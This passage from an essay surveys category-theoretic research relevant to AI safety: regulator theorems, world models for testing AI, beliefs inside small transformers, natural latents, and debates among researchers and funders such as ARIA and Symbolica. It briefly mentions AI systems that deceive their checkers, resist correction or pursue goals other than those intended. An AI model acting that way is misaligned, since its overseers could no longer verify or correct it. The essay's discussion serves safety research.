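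These beliefs are much simpler than most Bayesian ones. They list what is possible without assigning probabilities, and no two of them overlap. They also don't depend on observations, which makes sense in the example because a camera that is always level provides no new information.

The theorem therefore doesn't show that every successful controller models its environment. The thermostat in the heated room keeps the temperature between 17 and 22 degrees, but it violates the theorem's assumption because it never stops using its input. When it is on, it stays on at 20 degrees and switches off at 21, so its next state depends on the temperature as well as its current state. Baltieri and colleagues point out that controllers dealing with noise often work like this too. An AI that keeps responding to the world would usually violate the assumption as well.

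The assumptions may also leave little to prove. A commenter on *The Internal Model Principle*, an explanation of the classical theorem written during a fellowship on agent foundations, said that the theorem seemed to assume its conclusion. The author largely agreed, and replied that control theorists regard the assumptions as natural for a controller that is doing its job. The criticism also applies here to some extent, because if a controller runs on its own in step with the rest of the system, it is not very surprising that a map relates the two.

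Still, the link to Bayesian reasoning seems to be new, as Baltieri and colleagues knew of no earlier result that connected the two meanings of "model". Category theory contributed to the substance of the result as well as its notation. Baltieri and colleagues adapted their definition of a map from the systems theory on which DOTS builds, and this definition let them compare a closed system with one of its open parts. The theorem's proof also uses general facts about categories of uncertain processes.

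### Thermostats, doorstops and detectives

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, the same four researchers (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) soon dropped most of the assumptions. They start with an agent, an environment and a set of acceptable joint states. The agent is a good regulator if the system never leaves some non-empty set R of acceptable joint states once it enters R. The belief attributed to each agent state is the set of environment states that occur with it in R.

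For the thermostat, R can be the ten-state cycle from the earlier table, in which the heater is on at 17 to 21 degrees and off at 18 to 22. An observer can therefore interpret "on" as the belief that the room is between 17 and 21 degrees, and "off" as the belief that it is between 18 and 22. Suppose the heater is on and the thermostat reads 21. The room will warm to 22, which is within the range for "off", and the thermostat will switch off. The new belief is vaguer than the evidence allows, since a perfect reasoner would know that the temperature was exactly 22. The definition permits this because a reasoner may forget information it doesn't need.

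Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute beliefs to it that update consistently and always imply that its goal is met. Even a doorstop is a good regulator in this sense. It has only one state, so its attributed belief never changes, however complicated the room is. Virgo and colleagues call this a trivial interpretation and contrast it with a detective, whose state changes in detailed ways as clues come in. The thermostat is much closer to the doorstop than to the detective, because its two attributed beliefs share four of the six temperatures.

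Every good regulator does have a model in this sense, but that reveals little about any particular regulator. It is more useful to ask how much the attributed beliefs vary with the agent's state. Virgo and colleagues think much remains to be learned about this variation, and they don't offer a measure of it.

The observer also chooses which part of the world is the agent, what its goal is and which set R to use, and a different R can give different beliefs. A safety researcher would want to know whether an AI pursues the goal its developers intended or another that leads to the same behaviour so far, but the theorem can give a consistent interpretation for either goal. Virgo and colleagues suggest either studying every possible choice together, which they think category theory would suit well, or scoring the choices numerically. Alignment research seems to need some way to prefer one interpretation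 over another.

The proof translates one definition into the other line by line and uses only sets. It covers deterministic systems that change in steps, and Virgo and colleagues say that extending it to random systems isn't obvious. ARIA funded Capucci's part in both papers. A Japanese government research programme supported Baltieri, and the John Templeton Foundation supported Biehl and Virgo, so AI safety funding paid for only some of this work.

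### World models for an AI in a vat

Fernando Rosas's project for ARIA studies agents through the worlds that people might build to test them. ARIA describes its aim as finding the key variables and the right level of detail for simulating an AI's behaviour efficiently. The project uses computational mechanics, which studies the smallest models that can predict a process.

*AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) takes its title from a thought experiment about a brain that receives simulated sensations. An AI in a simulation can't detect any difference that never affects what it receives. If a delivery robot can't perceive colour, a tester can merge the states "red door, unlocked" and "blue door, unlocked", provided the colour doesn't later affect anything the robot can perceive. The robot would behave the same way, however intelligent it was.

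Merging states in this way doesn't always give the smallest possible simulation. Rosas and colleagues show that a tester can shrink some models further by allowing negative numbers in place of probabilities. The smaller model still gives the correct probabilities for everything the AI receives, but its hidden states no longer describe anything that could happen, so nobody can use them to follow the simulated world. If the tester instead requires a model whose states depend only on the past, there is a unique smallest one. The tester can use it to see what an agent could learn about the world from its own history.

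This trade-off matters for Safeguarded AI, which needs world models that experts can read. The smallest model that gives the right predictions may be useless to an auditor. Rosas and colleagues also consider models that run backwards, so that a tester could start from a bad outcome and look for its causes. They prove that only some models allow this.

A model can also look simple because of how the agent behaves. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, distinguish models of the environment, of the agent, and of the two as they actually interact. In their example, an agent can either re-toss a hidden coin or leave it alone, and it gets a noisy reading of the coin after each action.

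Suppose the readings are wrong 10% of the time. After a toss, one reading of heads makes the chance of heads 90%, a second makes it about 98.8%, and a third about 99.9%. An agent that never had to toss the coin again would need infinitely many states to track these beliefs exactly. But if the agent always tosses again after at most three readings, it can have at most seven different beliefs.

A small model that predicts this agent's interactions perfectly therefore contains no information about what would happen if the agent left the coin alone for a hundred steps. A safety case based on records of an AI's usual behaviour would have the same gap, and the situations it misses might be the ones that matter most.

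### Beliefs inside a trained network

The most direct evidence about trained AI comes from *Beliefs in feedback* (November 2026), by Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, including Rosas. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict sequences produced by interacting agents. Earlier work, including *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), had found that transformers can keep separate beliefs about processes that don't influence each other. *Beliefs in feedback* tests whether they still do this when each agent's actions become the other's observations.

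*From monoliths to modules* (2025) dealt with systems connected without feedback loops. A theorem extending that work shows that two agents in a feedback loop can produce any joint sequence of two signals. Being able to describe some data as two interacting agents therefore doesn't show that two agents produced it, since an observer can always make that division, as with Cartesian frames.

Some ways of drawing it, though, let an observer describe its beliefs with far fewer numbers than others. An observer who knows both agents' past actions, and whose initial beliefs about the agents are independent, can keep a separate belief about each. In one experiment, agents arranged in a ring passed signals to one another as in the game of telephone. Describing the belief about one agent takes 8 numbers, so separate beliefs about five agents take 40, while a general joint belief would take 59,048.

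The trained networks used the more compact form. With five agents, accounting for 95% of the variation in the network's internal activity took about a tenth as many dimensions as the joint beliefs would have needed. In a simpler experiment with two agents, Ehrlich and colleagues recovered both agents' belief states almost perfectly from the network's activity.

They then tested whether the network used these beliefs. They replaced only the part of its activity that encoded the belief about one agent with the corresponding part from a different sequence. The network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to what a perfect reasoner with the altered belief would predict. The same intervention didn't work well for every process they tried.

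The beliefs were harder to separate when the sequence omitted one agent's actions. The best possible predictor then needed about 22 dimensions instead of 8, and the trained networks' representations grew as well. Although the network had less to predict, an observer who cannot see one agent's actions has to keep track of how the two hidden states might be related. If the same thing happens in larger systems, researchers may find it harder to separate what a network has learned about each agent when its training data records only one side of their interactions.

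Ehrlich and colleagues hope that such methods will let people interpret, audit and steer the parts of a network one at a time. They made more progress towards this than the other work on agency in this section, but they used probability theory and linear algebra rather than category theory. The UK AI Security Institute and the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving supported three of the four researchers, including Rosas, and ARIA supported Baltieri.

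All the networks were small, and the researchers knew which agents had generated the data. Nobody has a list of the agents, or their possible states, behind the human text that a language model is trained on, so researchers would first have to discover which beliefs to look for.

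## How alignment researchers and category theorists have responded

Most of the categorical work on agency came from people who already used category theory. Alignment researchers with other backgrounds have shown some interest, especially in string diagrams, but few seem to have based their own research on category theory.

In *AI Alignment from a Category-Theoretic Point of View*, Moby-Dick (2026) asked users of the category theorists' discussion server who else was applying category theory to alignment. Two people answered. Baez named Safeguarded AI and said that most people who work on both AI safety and category theory were involved in it. Jonty Male named agent foundations, where researchers were increasingly using tools from applied category theory. Moby-Dick had also put forward "lative logic", which Patrik Eklund designed to stop a system from rewriting its own rules. Neither reply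 mentioned it, so neither was a judgment of the idea.

Dalrymple has also recommended Myers's systems theory to alignment researchers for designing AI systems rather than modelling the world. In an online discussion, he strongly supported describing each component of an AI system by its exact inputs and outputs, then wiring the components together into proposals for whole systems. Another participant offered to write a guide to Myers's book, which might help with embedded agency. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames had left researchers looking for a good way to describe a world that can be divided into agent and environment in several ways, and a theory of interfaces and the maps between them is a reasonable place to look. The offer to write a guide shows interest in the theory, but it isn't evidence that researchers have used it.

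### String diagrams and natural latents

John Wentworth's work on abstraction, which he presented at the 2021 summit, has become a theory of "natural latents" that he develops with David Lorell. A latent is something an agent infers but doesn't observe, such as the temperature behind a set of thermometer readings. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents that make the same predictions about the world but explain them with different latents. They give conditions under which one agent can be sure of translating its latents into the other's. Such a guarantee would help people state goals to an AI that thinks in different concepts.

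A natural latent must meet two conditions. It must account for everything the parts of a system have in common, so that the parts are independent once the latent is known (mediation). It must also be recoverable when any one part is missing (redundancy). The temperature of a gas roughly meets both conditions, since distant regions of the gas have little else in common and the temperature can be worked out from almost any region.

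A shed with two thermometers shows how the conditions work together. Suppose that the shed is at 18 to 22 degrees when the heating is on and at 3 to 7 degrees when it is off. Each thermometer is wrong by up to 2 degrees, and the two errors are unrelated. One agent thinks about the exact temperature, which satisfies mediation. The other cares only whether the heating is on, which satisfies redundancy because either reading reveals it. In a string diagram, where a dot copies the information on a wire, the relationship looks like this:

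```
                 ┌──[ thermometer A ]────────────────────── reading A
temperature ──●──┤
                 └──[ thermometer B ]──●─────────────────── reading B

└──[ above 12°? ]─── heating on?

                        is the same process as

                 ┌──[ thermometer A ]── reading A
temperature ──●──┼──[ thermometer B ]── reading B
                 └──[ above 12°? ]───── heating on?
```

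In the upper picture, the temperature is the only link between reading A and the other two outputs. One can tell the state of the heating from reading A just as well as from reading B, so the picture is also correct with the thermometers swapped. This means the temperature is also the only link between reading B and the other two outputs. All three outputs are therefore independent once the temperature is known, as in the lower picture, so the first agent can tell whether the heating is on from the temperature alone.

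This is obvious for a shed without a theorem. But the argument uses no facts about heat, so it applies to any two latents that meet the conditions, including ones inside an AI that nobody has named. If both agents have natural latents, each can translate the other's latents.

Wentworth and Lorell use a different notation in their own proofs. *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* (2023) uses Bayes nets, diagrams whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which. It treats each diagram as a statement about a set of probabilities and gives rules for deriving new diagrams from old ones. The "stitching" rule joins two diagrams along the variables they share, provided that nothing else links them. The "Frankenstein" rule builds a new diagram by taking each variable's incoming arrows from either of two diagrams, provided that a single ordering of the variables fits both.

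The rules also track errors, since real data rarely meets such conditions exactly. For example, if each of three dice shares at most 0.01 bits of information with the other two, the three are within 0.03 bits of complete independence. An engineer can carry such bounds through a proof one diagram at a time, as *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* does for the argument about the two agents, with any number of observations.

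Wentworth and Lorell have since become interested in string diagrams themselves. In *The Plan* (2025), a yearly research update, they list string diagrams among the next obstacles to a theory of abstraction. They remark that nearly every technical diagram, from electronic circuits to charts of dependencies, is a string diagram, and they want to know why. They would also like a proof that string diagrams can express every natural high-level description or, if they can't, to know what can.

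One commenter suggested that string diagrams are a minimal way to show both information passing forward in time and influences that stay separate, the "and then" and "while" of the kitchen example. Another thought the explanation was that people can't keep track of many interacting causes at once. No textbook has a diagram of why methanol freezes at −98°C and not at −96°C, because it would need far more arrows than anyone could follow.

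If the first explanation is right, an AI might organise its knowledge in similar diagrams. If the second is right, the diagrams reflect the limits of human readers, and a more capable mind could rely on concepts that no readable diagram captures. The methanol example supports the second explanation, though it doesn't rule out the first for the many systems that people do understand.

Some readers of the update had doubts about natural latents themselves, which better notation wouldn't resolve. One argued that Wentworth and Lorell had jumped from a few examples to a general theory that was "overly simplistic and probably basically useless".

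### What the translation adds

Vanessa Kosoy reviewed the 2023 post, found some of its rules "quite non-obvious", and asked whether they follow from the axioms of some kind of category. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, another agent foundations researcher, replied that he had been told a Bayes net is "just" a functor.

The kind of category matters when a model includes randomness. Tossing a coin and writing the result down twice is different from tossing two coins, and Markov categories keep this distinction. They let a modeller copy or discard any value, but copying a process's output is equivalent to running the process separately on two copies of its input only if the process is deterministic. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) defines a causal model as a functor from the category generated by a causal diagram to a Markov category. Observing a variable and intervening to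 set it then correspond to different string diagrams.

Kosoy accepted the point about functors but asked again for a derivation of the rules. The exchange illustrates the common complaint that category theory restates what people already know. Calling a Bayes net a functor does not necessarily give a researcher a new way to prove anything about it.

The best answer came from Lorxus, a researcher who had spent a summer on the question at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. In string diagrams, one of the rules becomes so trivial that it hardly needs stating. The joint independence rule, which completes the argument about the shed, follows as a short lemma. But Lorxus thought the stitching and Frankenstein rules probably wouldn't follow from the axioms this way. The published proof relies mainly on those two rules, so the categorical version has so far explained only the easier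 part.

A derivation from axioms could still be useful, because informal rules for diagrams can be wrong. Wentworth and Lorell's original list included a minor rule about reordering variables that was false in general, a mistake a reader helped them find. In 2024, however, Wentworth replaced all the minor rules with a single theorem whose proof takes a few lines of ordinary probability theory. Category theory is another way to make such a list more rigorous, but the theorem was simpler.

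The same discussion shows how hard the language is to learn. Kosoy, whose own theory is notoriously difficult, found Lorxus's explanation "difficult to parse" and had to ask what several terms meant. Following this work requires knowing about Bayes nets, natural latents and string diagrams, and few people know all three. Lorxus admitted that one of the main points should have been written up long before.

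The usual defence is that most users need only the diagrams. Few people who calculate with string diagrams check the theorems that justify them, just as few people who add fractions have studied how the rational numbers are constructed. This is a good defence for users, but it is weaker for researchers who want to extend the theory or check whether it is right, because they also have to learn the mathematics behind the diagrams.

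### An agent foundations meeting and a survey

The clearest sign of categorical work reaching alignment researchers comes from Agent Foundations 2026, a conference for about 35 people at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh from 2 to 6 March, the third in a series. Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025) invited applications in *Announcing* and listed the topics as decision theory, learning theory, abstractions and world models, causality, logical induction and bounded optimality.

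Category theory isn't on the list, but that means little because the entries are problems and subjects to which someone might apply it. In a reply to Moby-Dick on 5 March, Male mentioned papers under discussion "at the current conference". Male didn't name the conference, but the date fits. Male linked only one paper, the study of controllers and their internal models by Baltieri and colleagues, and it is unclear whether anyone gave a talk on it. Male also reported growing use of categorical tools in work on natural latents and in Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism.

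Other parts of the safety field have at least let category theorists present their ideas. Brown argued in *Category Theory*, a talk published by the safety organisation FAR.AI, that the subject could help people build AI systems that are easier to interpret and adapt.

*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of the field, shows more of Dalrymple's influence than of category theory's. It sorts research agendas partly by the core problems they address, using a list of problems from a 2023 post by Dalrymple. For example, it counts 24 agendas that address the difficulty of specifying human values and 6 that address an AI's reasons to resist correction. Many researchers with no interest in category theory could find such a list useful, so the survey's use of it is not evidence for or against the mathematics.

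### The black box

The most serious complaint, made by a commenter called Alex in August 2025 under Baez's *Safeguarded AI Meeting*, is that the categorical work doesn't examine the inside of trained neural networks. As Alex read it, the programme accepted networks as black boxes and filtered their output through a world model. Alex thought this wasn't enough, because a network can be deceptive, and wanted a "microscopic theory" of what goes on inside.

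Baez answered that Dalrymple was wisely agnostic about how powerful AI would work, because he was designing the system that checks the AI's answers, not the AI itself. This explains why the programme can do without a theory of networks, but it doesn't much help someone who wants to know whether a network is deceptive. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* worried that most of these proposals would work only once AI had become so good that the plan no longer mattered, but thought that enough of the plan could be salvaged to be of some use, particularly for securing software.

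Some categorical research does deal with the inside of networks. Causal abstraction tests whether a simple causal story is true of a complicated system by checking that changes to the system have the effects the story predicts. Interpretability researchers use it on neural networks, and the belief swap described in the previous section was a similar test. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* restates such comparisons between a story and a system as maps between functors. This could help researchers compare versions of the method, although it doesn't by itself reveal anything about a particular network.

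In *The Plan*, Wentworth and Lorell more directly suggest looking for approximately commutative diagrams inside neural networks. In a commutative diagram, two routes between the same points give the same result, such as simplifying a model and then running it, or running it and then simplifying. They say this search turns up some surprising solutions, including sparse activations, where only a few units are active at a time, but doesn't yet address the main question of how a network represents the structure of its environment.

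The complaint is fair about Safeguarded AI, which deliberately works outside the network, but too broad as a claim about applied category theory in general. Still, the best results on trained networks so far have needed little or no category theory, which weakens the defenders' case.

### Baez's reasons for staying out

Category theorists have had their own arguments about taking part. In February 2025 Baez posted a draft list of colleagues working on AI, which included two groups that ARIA supported. Corfield told him that the programme employed many more category theorists, and "even a category-theoretic philosopher", meaning himself. Baez replied that he had suspected as much but hadn't known how to find out. He then copied out nine projects from ARIA's list. By August he was calling it "remarkable" how many of Britain's applied category theorists were involved.

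Baez said he kept away from AI because he instinctively dislikes fashionable topics and thinks people mainly use AI to make the rich and powerful richer and more powerful. He was still glad that Britain was paying for safeguarded AI and not just AI, and thought that involving good mathematicians should improve its chances of success. He was pessimistic about AI safety in general because the race to develop AI seemed to take priority over it.

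He described the programme as a way for people to tell an AI exactly what they want and check that it does exactly that, which needn't involve giving the AI the right goals. In a 2026 reply to Moby-Dick, he said it was "not exactly about 'AI alignment'".

Tom Leinster, another category theorist, was suspicious of ARIA. It had quickly become a major source of money, its emails were full of management jargon, and he believed it had links to the military and intelligence world. Corfield, whom ARIA was funding, answered that the work had mostly been "great fun" and that he had seen nothing troubling. His answer is reassuring about the atmosphere in the theory projects, but a theorist at that stage would probably not know how anyone might use the results.

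### Mathematics that anyone can use

Baez's deeper worry is that if mathematics is useful, anyone can use it. He never decided to work on AI, but DOTS brought some of his mathematics of open systems into the field anyway.

Colin Rust, a reader of *Safeguarded AI Meeting*, thought this was true of all AI research. Training models on human feedback, for example, was meant to make them safer and arguably made them more capable too. He still thought that someone who aims at safety is more likely to promote it than someone who aims at capabilities. Baez agreed, but pointed out that category theorists could also avoid applications, or choose ones that seem likely to do good, such as measures of biodiversity or software for epidemiologists.

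He saw three options: do powerful applied mathematics and try to steer it towards good uses, avoid it if the possible harm is large, or stop worrying and let the consequences play out. He rejected the third as wilfully avoiding responsibility and was undecided between the other two. He said he could happily work on the mathematics of music, but doing only that would feel like shirking.

Capucci, who works on the programme, argued that category theorists' work is too abstract for them to rule out harmful applications, and that retreating to an ivory tower would waste the resources society has given them. He said they should therefore present their work in ways that encourage good uses, and be politically active. He believed the programme would do more good than harm, for instance by helping to balance electricity grids that rely more on renewable energy.

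Julian Rohrhuber was less willing to leave the matter to individuals. In a response that Baez shared, he compared category theorists to the nuclear physicists of the 1950s, whose public warnings helped lead to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The cryptographer Phillip Rogaway had argued ten years earlier that cryptographers had a similar responsibility. Rohrhuber thought the case was especially strong for category theorists in AI because the technology is part of an arms race of sorts. The leading AI models don't depend on category theory as bombs depended on physics, so the comparison exaggerates category theorists' present importance, though it is easier to agree on limits before a field becomes important.

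Some of the mathematics is already moving towards capabilities. *Working Paper* (2026) works towards a categorical framework for comparing designs for artificial general intelligence, and its references include Myers's manuscript on systems theory and Fong and Spivak's textbook. A tutorial at the 2026 meeting of ICML, a leading machine learning conference, directed its audience to the book *Categories for AGI*. In *category theory for agent networks*, Baez (2026) introduced a language for connecting language models in networks, built by his friend William Waites, a computer scientist and epidemiologist. The models can be set against one another to produce more robust results, which could make them safer, more capable or both.

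The risk from such work looks small for now, because AI companies have made rapid progress without it. The risk would grow if the safety programme succeeded and those companies trained their models on its tools, as Dalrymple hopes.

### Symbolica

Baez warned his colleagues with the story of Symbolica, a start-up whose investors paid for category theory in order to build AI. George Morgan, an engineer at Tesla, left after the company dismissed his concern that scaling up current deep learning methods couldn't solve every problem. The investor Vinod Khosla gave him $2 million to work on symbolic reasoning. A paper by Bruno Gavranović, Paul Lessard and others then proposed category theory as a common language for neural network designs. Khosla liked this direction and invested another $30 million.

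Morgan hired several category theorists but still preferred his original approach, and the two sides kept disagreeing. He fired some of them and had one removed from the office, and another resigned. They have signed non-disclosure agreements, so Baez's account lacks their version of events and Morgan's. Baez concluded that people who get rich from a mathematician's idea may then be able to fire the mathematician.

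Khosla's investment in Symbolica was several times what ARIA offered in its first call for theory, and both drew on the same small group of people. Neil Ghani is one of the category theorists Symbolica hired, and Baez also lists him among the people at the Glasgow Lab for AI Verification, which ARIA supports.

*Any thoughts on Symbolica?*, a question on an alignment forum, noted that the company didn't describe its work in terms of safety, although many people behind it had links to the Topos Institute. It asked whether Symbolica's research would make AI easier to verify, or would mostly advance capabilities and so add to the danger. If the company's approach worked, it could plausibly have made AI both easier to verify and more capable.
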